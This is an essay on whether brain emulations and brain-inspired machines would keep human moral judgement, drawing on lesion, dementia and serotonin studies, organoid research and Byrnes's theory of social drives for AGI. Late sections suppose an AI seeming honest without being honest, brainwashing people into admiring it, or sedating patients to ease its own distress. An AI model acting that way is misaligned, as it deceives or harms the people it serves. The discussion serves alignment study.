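The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead and above the eyes. It connects to the regions that produce bodily emotional responses, such as sweating. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people who had lost much of this area on both sides in adulthood, four through burst blood vessels and two through tumour surgery.

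Their full-scale IQs ranged from 84 to 143, with an average of 106, and their mood was normal. But pictures of disasters and mutilations, which make most people's palms sweat slightly, had a weaker effect than normal on all six. A neuropsychologist who didn't know what the study was testing used interviews and reports from their families to rate their empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life. Five of the six were severely impaired in all three.

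The researchers compared the six with 12 healthy people and with 12 patients with brain damage outside the areas thought to matter for emotion. Everyone read 50 scenarios and answered yes or no to questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?"

| Kind of scenario | Number | Example | Answers of the six patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | | No significant difference from either group |
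| Impersonal harm | 11 | Diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one | No significant difference from either group |
| Personal harm, little conflict | 8 | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All said no every time |
| Personal harm, strong conflict | 13 | Smothering one's baby to save a number of people | Yes more often than either group |

In the last row, the odds of a yes were 4.7 times as high among the six as among the healthy people. At that ratio, if healthy people said yes to such a question 40 per cent of the time, the six would say yes about 76 per cent of the time. The six were more willing to say yes than both other groups in all 13 scenarios.

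Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the ordinary rules, such as not hurting people and saving as many as possible. The patients answered like everyone else when these rules agreed. But they had lost the horror of hurting someone that pulls most people towards refusing when the rules conflict.

The estimate is rough because it comes from only six patients. The difference from healthy people only just reached significance (p = 0.05 after correction), though the difference from the other brain-damaged patients was clearer (p = 0.02). In addition, the question was about what participants would do, which can differ from what they think is right, as the students in Tassy's study showed.

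*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites later work by two other teams, led by Ciaramelli and Thomas, whose patients were also more willing to harm one person to benefit several. It also describes a study in which Moretto's team measured sweating. Healthy people who sweated more in response to a dilemma were less willing to do the harm, and patients showed no such response before they agreed to it.

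*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such studies, reports that these patients also judge an action mostly by its outcome and neglect the intention behind it. Utilitarians would approve of the patients' other answers, but this result is harder to see as an improvement. If the hospital director's copy had this fault, it might punish a nurse for an accident and overlook a deputy who had tried and failed to steal morphine.

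The damage does more than make patients cold. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients with this damage reject unfair offers more often than other people. The paper therefore questions whether a weaker emotional response can explain both these rejections and the patients' answers to the moral dilemmas. It also notes that the game involved real money, whereas nobody had to act on the dilemmas. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the damage both dulls emotions that concern other people and leaves anger at a personal slight poorly controlled. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, think the exact function of the region is still unclear. That makes it harder for a modeller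 to know which errors in it matter most.

"Intact intelligence" also needs some qualification. Besides problems with empathy and moral judgement, Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list false memories and difficulty with making decisions about value, imagining the future and recognising emotions. An IQ test misses most of these problems, as would many of the tests engineers would use to decide that an emulation "works".

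### Dementia and the gradual loss of concern

An emulation could also go wrong gradually. In the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, the frontal lobes slowly deteriorate, and personality changes often appear before serious memory problems. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites several studies in which these patients lacked empathy and, like patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, were more likely to accept directly harming someone to help a larger number of people.

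The disease is weaker evidence than an injury would be that the rest of the mind can stay intact, because it spreads and eventually damages much else. It matters to the minister because the change is gradual. Early on, a patient may be able to chat sensibly with a stranger, and only someone who knew her five years ago could say that she has stopped caring about her children. A copy whose learning rules slowly weakened its concern would also look normal on any one day.

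### Damage before a person has learned right from wrong

The adults in these studies had lived ordinary moral lives for decades before they were injured. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two patients, first reported by Anderson and colleagues, who had no such background.

A vehicle ran over one of the patients when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, and her parents noticed nothing wrong until she was three, when punishment had little effect on her. As a teenager she lied constantly, stole from her family and attacked other people. She had a baby at 18 and was dangerously careless with it. Surgeons removed a tumour from the other patient's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. He did tolerably well at school, but afterwards ran up debts, stole, threatened people and ignored his child. Neither patient showed guilt. Both had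 stable homes, attentive parents and well-behaved siblings.

Both had normal scores for general knowledge, verbal reasoning and memory. But when the researchers asked them to reason about moral dilemmas, they mostly considered how to avoid punishment, which is typical of a ten-year-old. Adults with comparable injuries do well on this test. The same team had studied more than 25 such adults, who seldom stole or attacked anyone and were usually the main victims of their own bad decisions.

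Two patients can't show how often this happens, and the boy's injury was only on one side. Later work supports the idea that age at injury matters. In *Arrested development*, Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) compared people injured in childhood with people injured as adults, using simple stories in which someone could gain by breaking a moral rule or hurting somebody. Those injured in childhood approved of such selfish acts more often than the comparison participants did, while those injured as adults rejected them as people normally do. In the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, a member of the team compares the early patients to psychopaths but adds that a typical psychopath has no such damage.

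*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* also cites two studies in which injuries earlier in life did less harm to general mental abilities and more to social and moral reasoning. This is surprising, since young brains usually recover better. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* offers two explanations. Other parts of the brain may need signals from this region to develop normally. And someone injured later can still use what she learned before the injury.

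If the second explanation is right, it matters a great deal when an error takes effect. If the scan had damaged the director's copy but left its store of experience readable, the copy would be like someone injured at sixty, with a lifetime of moral habits to fall back on. It would probably still refuse a bribe. An error in the learning rules would leave those habits intact at first but affect everything the copy learned afterwards, such as how to treat the staff of a ministry it had never worked in. The infant emulation raised in a virtual world would have no earlier habits, so with a faulty learning rule it might resemble the girl injured at 15 months.

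The adult cases give the optimists some support, since these patients kept most of their moral judgements and seldom became criminals. But all of these people could talk, reason and remember facts, so these abilities are poor evidence that someone's motives are sound.

### What a change in serotonin does

Most modellers would notice an error as crude as a brain injury, such as a missing part of the frontal lobe. They would find it much harder to notice that the model had slightly too much or too little serotonin.

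Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, gave healthy volunteers citalopram, a common antidepressant that leaves more serotonin available between neurons. On other occasions, the same people took a placebo or atomoxetine, which acts on another chemical, noradrenaline. According to NEJM Clinician, there were 24 volunteers, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which treatment was being given.

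On citalopram, the volunteers more often judged it wrong to harm one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as in pushing a man off a bridge. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where a rejection costs the other player money. Both effects were stronger in people who scored high on empathy. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* describes the reverse experiment, in which people with artificially lowered serotonin rejected more offers. Because the two results agree, the first is less likely to have been a fluke of a small sample.

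It's less clear that the volunteers cared more about other people. In these dilemmas "yes" always means acting, so a person who becomes more hesitant will look more scrupulous. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* discusses the hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something unpleasant to happen, whether to themselves or to someone else.

A later experiment separates these possibilities better. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, let people trade money against painful shocks to themselves or to a stranger. Most people demand more money to shock the stranger than to be shocked themselves. Citalopram made them more reluctant to accept shocks for either person, so its effect was not specific to the suffering of others. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, reduced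 their extra reluctance to hurt the stranger. This result comes closer to showing a change in moral concern than the dilemmas do, because the volunteers' own gain was at stake.

Whether either change is for the worse depends on the situation. *Normal Human Variation* reports an objection by the philosophers Harris and Chan, who fear that people made more averse to causing harm would fail to act when they should. Their example is Jasper Schuringa, the passenger who overpowered a terrorist on a plane while others stayed in their seats. The paper replies that the drug had been tested on dilemmas about harming innocent people, which often have no agreed solution, whereas hardly anyone has moral doubts about stopping a terrorist. That reply seems right. But the minister needs a copy that matches the director, even if a different copy would be more moral on average. She has a record of what the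 director did, and it becomes a less useful guide if the copy differs from the director in either direction.

The drug studies also give a reason to doubt that learning rules are the part most sensitive to copying errors. The volunteers' answers changed within hours, so the most likely cause is a change in how their circuits responded, and a model with learning turned off could make the same mistake. Most existing brain models leave out serotonin and dopamine altogether, which is a larger error than any dose of citalopram would introduce.

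### How far copying errors would resemble injuries and drugs

Strokes and tumours destroy one region and spare the rest. A scanner is more likely to make small errors everywhere, and whether these matter depends on whether they point the same way. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equally strong inputs, and the model gets each strength wrong by about 10 per cent at random. The errors mostly cancel out, and the total will typically be wrong by 10/√10,000, or 0.1 per cent. If a mistaken assumption about one receptor makes all 10,000 strengths 10 per cent too high, the total is 10 per cent too high as well. (Random errors cancel less well in a real neuron, whose excitatory and inhibitory inputs nearly balance, because a small error in each can be large compared with the difference between them.)

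So random errors may do surprisingly little, while a systematic error would act more like a drug than an injury. Like a drug, it would also change how the whole network responds while leaving the wiring intact. But the volunteers took only a single dose of citalopram. If the error were permanent, the copy's learning rules might compensate for it over the following weeks or make it worse, and we can't tell which from the effects of one dose.

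A faulty copy could also be easier to repair than an injured brain. Neurologists can't replace lost prefrontal cortex, but programmers could repeatedly change a number in the copy and run it again, restoring a backup if a change made it worse. This helps only if they can tell when they have reached the right number. Many settings would fit the recordings they have, and some of those might give the copy the director's vocabulary but a different temper.

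The comparison with injured or drugged brains may also make emulation look safer than it is. Those brains are still alive, and their cells keep themselves within workable limits. Wrong equations could put a model into states that no brain can be in. Nobody has evidence about the moral character of a mind in such a state, and studies of patients can't supply it.

Brain injuries don't all change moral judgement in the same direction. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex made people more willing to sacrifice one person for several, while damage to the hippocampus made them less willing. A faulty copy might therefore be callous, but it might equally be timid, irritable or absurdly strict. The pessimists are probably right that a copy can work and still have an altered character, but we don't know how large an error that would take, because no one has measured how moral judgement changes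 with the size of an error in a brain model.

### Checking the copy against the director

The minister could try to settle the matter by testing the copy. Suppose that when an influential hospital demands medicines that sicker patients elsewhere need more, the director refuses 85 per cent of the time. The minister wants to know whether the copy's figure has fallen to 80 per cent. If the copy makes 10,000 such decisions a year, that drop would mean 500 more cases in which the sicker patients lose out.

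She has to decide how often she is prepared to be wrong. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference if it exists. The number of trials needed from the original and from the copy is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. With p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.80, the sum in square brackets is 0.2875, the squared difference is 0.0025, and n comes to about 900. The number depends heavily on how small a change she wants to detect.

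| Refusals fall from 85% to | Trials needed from each |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 70 |
| 75% | about 250 |
| 80% | about 900 |
| 84% | about 20,600 |

A change as large as the one in Koenigs's patients would be easy to detect. If it raised yes answers from 40 to 76 per cent, about 26 trials each from the original and the copy would be enough. The difficulty would be choosing the questions, because the patients' answers to the impersonal dilemmas and the easy personal ones looked normal. An examiner who used only those questions could run thousands of trials and still pass all six patients.

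A careful examiner would therefore test many kinds of choice, such as promises, bribes, accidents and the treatment of rude subordinates. But with ten kinds, each tested at the 5 per cent level, a perfect copy would have about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one by bad luck. The standard correction uses a level of 0.5 per cent for each kind, which raises the number of trials needed to about 1,500 per kind, or 15,000 in all. At one trial a minute, the director would need 250 hours. She is dying and may not want to spend that much of her remaining time on tests.

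The copy could easily answer many questions, because the operators could restore it to the same state before each one, so that it never got tired or remembered earlier questions. But more answers from the copy can't make up for too few from the director. If she gave 100 answers of one kind before the scan, her own rate would be so uncertain that the minister could reliably detect only a fall of about ten percentage points or more, even if the copy answered a million questions. To detect a fall of five points, the minister would need at least 400 answers from the director, and 400 would be enough only if the copy gave unlimited answers.

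Giving both of them the same questions can reduce the number needed, because the minister can then count the questions on which their answers differ. If they would differ on only 20 per cent, about 630 questions are enough instead of 900. But 900 slightly altered versions of the same story contain less information than 900 separate stories, so an examiner who reuses one story will need more questions.

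All of this has to happen before the scan, because the scan destroys the brain. If the copy turns out to be oddly harsh about accidents and nobody asked the director about them, the minister can't go back and ask. She can look for an old case in the hospital's files or ask the deputies what they remember, but she will be comparing the copy's controlled answers with a handful of anecdotes.

She would also want to know how much the director's own answers varied. People contradict themselves from one week to the next, so a copy that disagrees with the director on a tenth of the questions may be doing no worse than the director would have. The examiners could measure this by giving the director the same questions twice, some weeks apart, while she was alive. But this would only show how much she varied over weeks, and errors in learning rules might take months or years to appear. If the copy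 became less patient after a year of allocating medicines, the cause might be a wrong number in an equation, or the same work might have made the director less patient too. To tell which, somebody would have to know how that year would have changed her.

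## Computers built from neurons or on the brain's design

If the director died before anyone could scan her, engineers might offer the minister other machines that could in some sense be called human. One runs on living neurons grown from human cells, and another on chips that signal in spikes as neurons do. A third has artificial versions of the drives that make people care about each other. The last is an ordinary AI model adjusted to match recordings of human brain activity. None of them copies a particular person, so the minister couldn't use the director's record to predict how they would treat the patients in the north.

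| Taken from the brain | What could come across | What the makers would still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Living cells | The ability to learn, and perhaps one day to feel | Senses, a body, drives and an upbringing |
| Chip design | Low energy use | Everything that matters morally |
| Learning and drives | Concern for others, if the makers copy the right drives correctly | An upbringing |
| Recorded activity | Some of the distinctions that people's brains draw between situations | A reason to act on those distinctions |

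### Training living neurons

To make human neurons, technicians take skin or blood cells from a donor, return them to an embryo-like state with chemical or genetic signals, and guide them to become neurons. Some laboratories spread the neurons in a flat layer, while others let them grow into a neural organoid, a clump of tissue a few millimetres across that organises itself somewhat like a developing brain. Either can sit on a grid of electrodes that stimulates the cells and records their electrical spikes.

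The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 2022, when Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that cultured neurons had learned to play the video game Pong. Their system, DishBrain, used around 800,000 cells, according to Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’*. Electrodes signalled the ball's position to some of the cells, and the activity of other groups of cells moved the paddle. The cells received a short, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of random stimulation when it missed.

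The researchers relied on a theory that neurons adjust to make their input more predictable. The cells could do this only by hitting the ball, so the researchers expected them to get better at it without being given a wish to win. Rallies got somewhat longer within minutes, and cultures that received no feedback didn't improve in the same way. The paper's title claimed that the neurons "exhibit sentience", by which the team meant that they responded adaptively to sensory signals. In the same journal, other neuroscientists objected to the word, and the experiment gave no evidence that anything felt good or bad to the cells.

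In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. The neurons were on the CL1, a device the company had put on the market the year before. Futurism's *This is Your Brain Playing Doom* explains that software turns the game's video into patterns of electrical stimulation and the neurons' firing patterns into actions. For example, one firing pattern makes the character shoot. The character wandered about, fired at enemies and died often, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*.

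The neurons may have contributed less than they appear to in the video. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, points to notes that Sean Cole, the independent researcher behind the demonstration, published with his code. Cole warns that the decoder, the conventional program that turns spikes into moves, "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it may learn to play the game itself and ignore the neurons. He therefore included settings that let others take the neurons out of the loop and see whether play gets worse.

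Cole's comment that the CL1 "performs NO computation" sounds worse than it is. Buntz explains that the device passes signals to and from the cells, while the learning software and the game run on another machine. This leaves open whether the cells do anything useful. The virtual fly and the walking worm raise the same difficulty, because when a trainable program sits between a nervous system and a body, good behaviour may come from the program.

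An experiment at the University of California, Santa Cruz, is more convincing because it had suitable controls. Ash Robbins and colleagues connected organoids grown from mouse cells to a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. When an organoid did badly, an algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate. Organoids trained this way balanced the pole better than those that received random stimulation or none.

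Suppose engineers trained a culture to allocate antibiotics in this way, with regular stimulation after each good decision and noise after each bad one. If it worked, the culture would learn whatever pattern of firing led to regular stimulation, but the cells would have no more idea of a patient than of a paddle. This would be moral performance only in a minimal sense, because the engineers would have made all the moral judgements when they decided which allocations to reward.

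### Whether organoids could feel anything

In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists met for three days at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA fifty years earlier. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* summarizes their discussion of the capacities of organoids.

The largest organoids have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee. They show coordinated activity, and some have lived for nearly two years. They can't grow beyond a few millimetres because they have no blood vessels, and oxygen has to seep in from outside. Researchers get round this by joining organoids that resemble different brain regions, usually two to four kinds, into "assembloids" in which a signal can pass from one part to the next. They also transplant human organoids into animals, mostly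 rodents. The human neurons then have a blood supply and connect with the animal's neurons, and in some experiments they respond when the animal sees or feels something.

The Asilomar Conference report concludes that current organoids are unlikely to be sentient. They lack the connections between the thalamus and cortex that many researchers consider essential to consciousness in mammals. Unless transplanted, they also have no senses, no way to act and no internal environment to regulate. But honeybees may well be sentient, and some organoids have more neurons than a bee.

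The comparison with bees is a reason for caution but is weak evidence about any particular organoid. About four fifths of a person's neurons are in the cerebellum, and people born without one are still conscious, so the number of neurons can't be what matters most. A bee's neurons belong to a complete nervous system that steers a body towards food and away from danger. On Seth's view, an organoid has the living cells that a digital upload lacks, but it doesn't regulate a body, and he thinks feelings arise from that regulation.

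Participants at Asilomar wanted researchers to start monitoring organoids before there is a clear problem. They suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that seem sentient, looking for sustained brain rhythms or signs that the tissue represents its own state, and agreeing on what combination of size, complexity and function should trigger an ethical review. This is sensible, but nobody can yet say where the threshold should be, because scientists don't agree on what consciousness is. The participants also asked what donors should know. Someone happy to give skin cells for dementia research might object to their use as computer parts.

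### Human cells without a human upbringing

Suppose the director had left a skin sample instead of a scan. Researchers could use it to grow an organoid with all of her genes, and a hopeful deputy might think the organoid had some of her kindness too. The Asilomar report says donors may worry that an organoid could keep their memories, a possibility it calls scientifically implausible.

A human genome has about 3 billion letters, and since each letter is one of four, it holds at most 6 billion bits of information. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome described only these connections, it could supply one bit for roughly every 17,000 of them. So genes can set out general rules for building a brain, but they can't list the connections in which a particular person stores what she has learned. Nothing the director learned, including how to own up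 to mistakes, changed the genes of the skin cell that became the organoid.

Genes shape temperament, so an organoid might carry some of its cell donor's predispositions. But a predisposition needs experience to act on. To learn that broken promises hurt people, a creature needs to meet people, make promises and see what happens when it breaks them. A dish of neurons that has only played Pong has had no chance to learn what a promise is.

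Supplying the experience would not be enough either. The girl injured at 15 months had human cells, attentive parents and well-behaved siblings, and still grew up without apparent guilt. In *Two paths forward*, a chapter of an online series on AI safety, Steven Byrnes points to wolves and chimpanzees that sometimes maimed the people who had raised them lovingly from birth. He also mentions the opposite case, children who grew up wild or in the worst Romanian orphanages. A human moral outlook seems to need both a suitable brain and a suitable upbringing, and an organoid in a dish has at best a small part of one of them.

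### Chips that signal like neurons

A neuromorphic chip is modeled on how the brain handles signals. An ordinary computer uses a lot of energy constantly moving data between memory and processor. A neuromorphic chip stores the strength of each artificial connection beside the circuit that uses it, and its artificial neurons do almost nothing until a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion such neurons on 1,152 chips.

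These chips might one day make it cheaper to run an upload, since uploads are so similar to the programs the chips are designed for. But the design does not provide any moral knowledge or concern. A neuromorphic chip could run a faithful copy of the director, a copy of a psychopath or a program that recognises smells, and its circuits would work the same way for all three. An advertisement for a "brain-like" computer should therefore not reassure the minister unless it specifies what besides the chip's design is brain-like.

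### Copying the drives behind compassion

Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, proposes to copy something much closer to morality. He wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn almost anything a person can, to care about people in roughly the way people do.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, amygdala and cerebellum, starts nearly blank and builds its picture of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits specified by genes, which make food rewarding when a person is hungry and injury unpleasant. He thinks similar circuits underlie compassion, spite, pride and the wish to be liked. Engineers could work out how these circuits operate, leave out the ones for spite, and write the rest into the AGI's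 reward function, the part of its program that scores what happens and so determines what it learns to want. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises this division as a remarkable synthesis, though its author had been thinking along similar lines since 2016 and is hardly a neutral judge.

The difficulty is explaining how a circuit laid down before birth could respond to something a person learns at forty. Suppose the director reads in a letter that her deputy's son has died. Her knowledge of the deputy, his son and death is a pattern of activity in her cortex. That pattern formed during her life and differs from anyone else's, so her genes can't have wired it to a circuit for sympathy. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another chapter of the series, calls this a symbol grounding problem, because the brain has to connect unlabelled, learned concepts with the innate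 reactions they should set off.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes's preprint on the problem, offers a solution in several steps.

1. Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and touch. Together they switch on a signal that means, roughly, "person".
2. Learning circuits, mostly in and around the amygdala, come to predict this signal. Eventually the thought of a person is enough to switch it on, just as someone afraid of spiders may shudder at the word.
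3. The brainstem directs attention, so that these circuits learn from the right things. When a spider interrupts a daydream, attention jumps to the spider before the fear takes hold, so the person learns to fear spiders and not the daydream.
4. When the "person" signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is therefore likely to be the other person's. Circuits that learned to read the director's own feelings now read her deputy's, for a fraction of a second.
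5. Another circuit turns this reading into a reward or a penalty.

The last step calculates a reward, roughly R = a × f × p, where p is how much pleasure (positive) or distress (negative) the other person seems to feel, f is how far the brain treats that person as a friend (positive) or an enemy (negative), and a is how much the encounter seems to matter. If the deputy's distress gives p = −0.8, he counts as a friend at f = 0.5, and a = 1, the director's reward is −0.4. His grief makes her feel bad, so she has a motive to comfort him. If he were an enemy at f = −0.5, the same grief would give her a reward of +0.4, and she would enjoy it.

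In Byrnes's theory, the same circuit produces compassion and, with its sign reversed, spite. Envy depends on a brief reading of someone's feelings as much as sympathy does, so the reading alone isn't kindness. Byrnes distinguishes this brief reading from ordinary empathy, which lasts longer, often takes effort, and makes a person share the feeling she has noticed.

The circuit would also explain why people want others to think well of them. It is most active when someone makes eye contact or calls our name, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about us. We therefore learn to want that person to feel good about us in particular. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls this drive Approval Reward, and he calls the more general desire for others to feel good Sympathy Reward. He thinks an AGI would need both. A powerful machine with only Sympathy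 Reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, because it would care only about people feeling pleasure. He argues that people's pride in being honest, keeping to rules and respecting what others want comes from Approval Reward.

### How well supported the theory is

Byrnes says his confidence falls as the argument goes on. He considers the early steps secure, feels fairly good about the step on reading other people's feelings, and calls the particular circuits for compassion and approval speculative. He can only guess where many of the neurons are. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the earlier online version of the preprint, he cites experiments in which rats freed trapped rats they were friendly with, but he grants that a simpler explanation would work, perhaps that rats just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

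He also guesses that the circuits that read other people's feelings are in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. The patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fit this guess quite well, since they knew the rules but had lost much of their empathy. However, they would fit many other theories too, and they are the only human evidence of that kind here. If he is right about the location, engineers can't get concern for others by copying the steering subsystem alone, because they would also need the right learning circuits, connected in the right places.

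One critic, whose exchange with Byrnes appears with *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, says that the third step isn't selective enough. When a person sees a spider in a dark corner, her cortex also represents the corner, a friend standing nearby and the feel of her own clothes, and the critic asks why she doesn't come to fear all of them. Byrnes replies that attention moves about ten times a second, so when the fear registers she is mostly thinking about the spider. This is plausible for spiders, which stand out, but less so for a crowded ward where six people show different feelings at once. An AGI that attached its sympathy to the wrong person there could do real damage.

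Byrnes denies that the theory, even if correct, would give any easy guarantee. If an AGI were within the normal human range in every respect, its makers could predict its behaviour by looking at people. But it will have a different childhood, probably no human body and only an approximate copy of the drives, and it might have ten times as many artificial neurons as would fit in a human skull. Its makers would therefore have to understand exactly how drives and experience combine to produce a conscience, and nobody does.

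Designers would also have to decide whom the AGI should care about. People have innate detectors that respond to faces and voices, but experience also shapes whom they care about, so some people worry about flies and others don't care about strangers. An AGI with slightly wrong detectors might be indifferent to human beings, or it might divert money from hospitals to the welfare of teddy bears. It might also feel closer to other machines than to people. Byrnes suggests tuning it to respond to people in particular and letting it treat animals well because people want that.

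### Honesty when nobody can check

A more serious doubt is about power. People often behave well partly because they might get caught behaving badly, and a machine much cleverer than its supervisors would rarely have to worry about that. Byrnes was unsure for a long time whether this would ruin the plan, and presents the dispute as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist says that the desire for approval restrains people only when they have roughly equal power. A far more powerful machine that wanted admiration could brainwash everyone into admiring it. The optimist answers that people also care what a fictional character or a dead hero would think of them. Such a person wants to deserve a good opinion rather than to cause one, since the character or hero will never form one. The director seems to have been like this, since she admitted mistakes she could have hidden.

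Byrnes tentatively thinks a motive of this kind could persist in a very powerful machine, but would develop only under certain conditions. He describes two ways this could happen. The machine might pick up values from people whose approval it wants. Its makers could choose those people, but Byrnes fears it would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because they would react to how it seemed. Alternatively, the machine might start with a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. It would then come to admire others who share these tastes, and take pride in being truthful itself. Byrnes prefers this second way, partly because he thinks it explains his own scruples about honesty, and he admits that this may bias him.

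His favourite plan is a machine that can read every book and website but can't alter them, and that tells people frankly what it thinks they should do about dangerous AI. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he expects the other plans to fail more badly. The plan also assumes that someone has already built a powerful machine with a brain-like ability to learn but no conscience. That is a reason to worry about research that explains the learning subsystem first.

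Others doubt that human drives are the right model. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours as long as it behaves safely whenever it has the opportunity to do something dangerous. That is a fair point about safety, and it might satisfy a minister who only wants her medicines delivered. It helps less if she wants a machine to act on its own for years, because nobody can list in advance all the opportunities it will have. A motive that would lead it to act decently in unforeseen cases would then be very valuable, whether or not it came from a human brain.

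### Machines that can be hurt

Other researchers would start with the body. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose robots made of soft material full of sensors, which can tear or wear out and must keep themselves in working order. They think such a robot would have something at stake, and that signals about its own condition could play the part that feelings play in us. They suggest giving a robot that can feel two starting rules, to feel good and to feel empathy.

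The roboticist Minoru Asada argued in the same year that artificial pain might lead robots to empathy and then to morality. A robot with its own pain signals could learn to connect them with signs of pain in others, first as a kind of emotional contagion and later as sympathy. His laboratory in Osaka has given a child-faced robot called Affetto a skin sensor that can tell a stroke from a blow, and Affetto can grimace when someone hits it. But a pressure sensor wired to a motor would produce a grimace whether or not the robot felt pain. And Danziger's patients had empathy without ever having felt physical pain, so this route to empathy can't be the only one.

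Most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions and respond suitably. In *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argue that such machines, without feelings of their own, would resemble sociopaths, who can read other people well and use that knowledge against them. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio say more bluntly that "All machines by default are psychopaths" in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2021).

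Comparing machines to psychopaths is useful up to a point. A machine can know what hurts people without minding, as some psychopaths seem to. But a psychopath also wants money, excitement and his own way, and a machine without feelings needn't want any of these. Lacking feelings doesn't by itself make a machine callous. The danger comes when it has goals of its own and doesn't weigh other people's suffering against them.

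Gonier and colleagues want engineers to study how the brain empathises and build algorithms from what they find, instead of starting from philosophers' principles. They concede that success may only be recognisable from a machine's behaviour, through a sort of Turing test that compares its empathy with people's. A machine without empathy could easily pass such a test, just as psychopathic offenders gave mostly ordinary answers to moral dilemmas.

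Naoto Yoshida and Man tested the idea on simulated agents in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). Each agent had to keep its own internal state within healthy limits and learned how by trial and reward. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's state. In another, its own state also got worse when its partner's did. Across three simple environments, the agents helped each other only when their states were linked.

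This result fits the distinction between understanding and concern, perhaps too neatly. If a partner's hunger lowers an agent's own score, feeding the partner protects that score, and a good learning program will learn to do it. The experiment confirms that giving an agent information about suffering doesn't by itself give it a reason to help. It doesn't show that the agents felt anything, and their environments were too simple to offer another way to avoid the loss in score.

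A cleverer agent would have alternatives to helping. Someone who can't bear to see a person suffer may help or may leave the room. Byrnes notes that people half-consciously decide whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, partly according to which feels better. A machine in charge of a hospital ward could relieve the distress it shares with the patients by treating them, sedating them all or disconnecting its own sensors. To rule out the last two, its makers would need it to care about the patients and not merely about its own distress.

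If artificial pain really hurt, the engineers would have created something that can suffer and then deliberately made it suffer. Man and Damasio's robot would need at least some bad feelings to do its job. The minister might get a more considerate administrator this way, but she would have an obligation to consider its welfare. It would also be hard to justify hurting thousands of prototypes to find out how much pain a machine needs to feel before it treats people kindly.

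### Tuning AI on brain recordings

Researchers can also change an existing AI model so that it fits people's brain activity better. They play stories to volunteers in a brain scanner, which tracks blood flow in small cubes of tissue, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. They give the same stories to the model and use its internal activity to predict the scans.

In the simplest version, the predicted brain activity is ŷ = W × h(x), where x is a stretch of the story, h(x) is the model's internal activity when it processes x, and W is a table of weights. Researchers had long compared models with brains by fitting W without changing the model. In "brain-tuning" they also change the model, and therefore h, to bring ŷ closer to the recorded brain activity y. Afterwards they can discard W and keep the altered model.

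In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2025), Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva tuned speech models on brain scans. The tuned models relied less on the sound of words and did better on tasks that depended on their meaning. In a second study that year, Moussa and Toneva tuned models on scans from several people at once. These models needed about a fifth as much data to predict a new person's brain activity, and their predictions improved by up to 50 per cent. So the models do learn something useful from the scans, and much of it seems to be common to different listeners.

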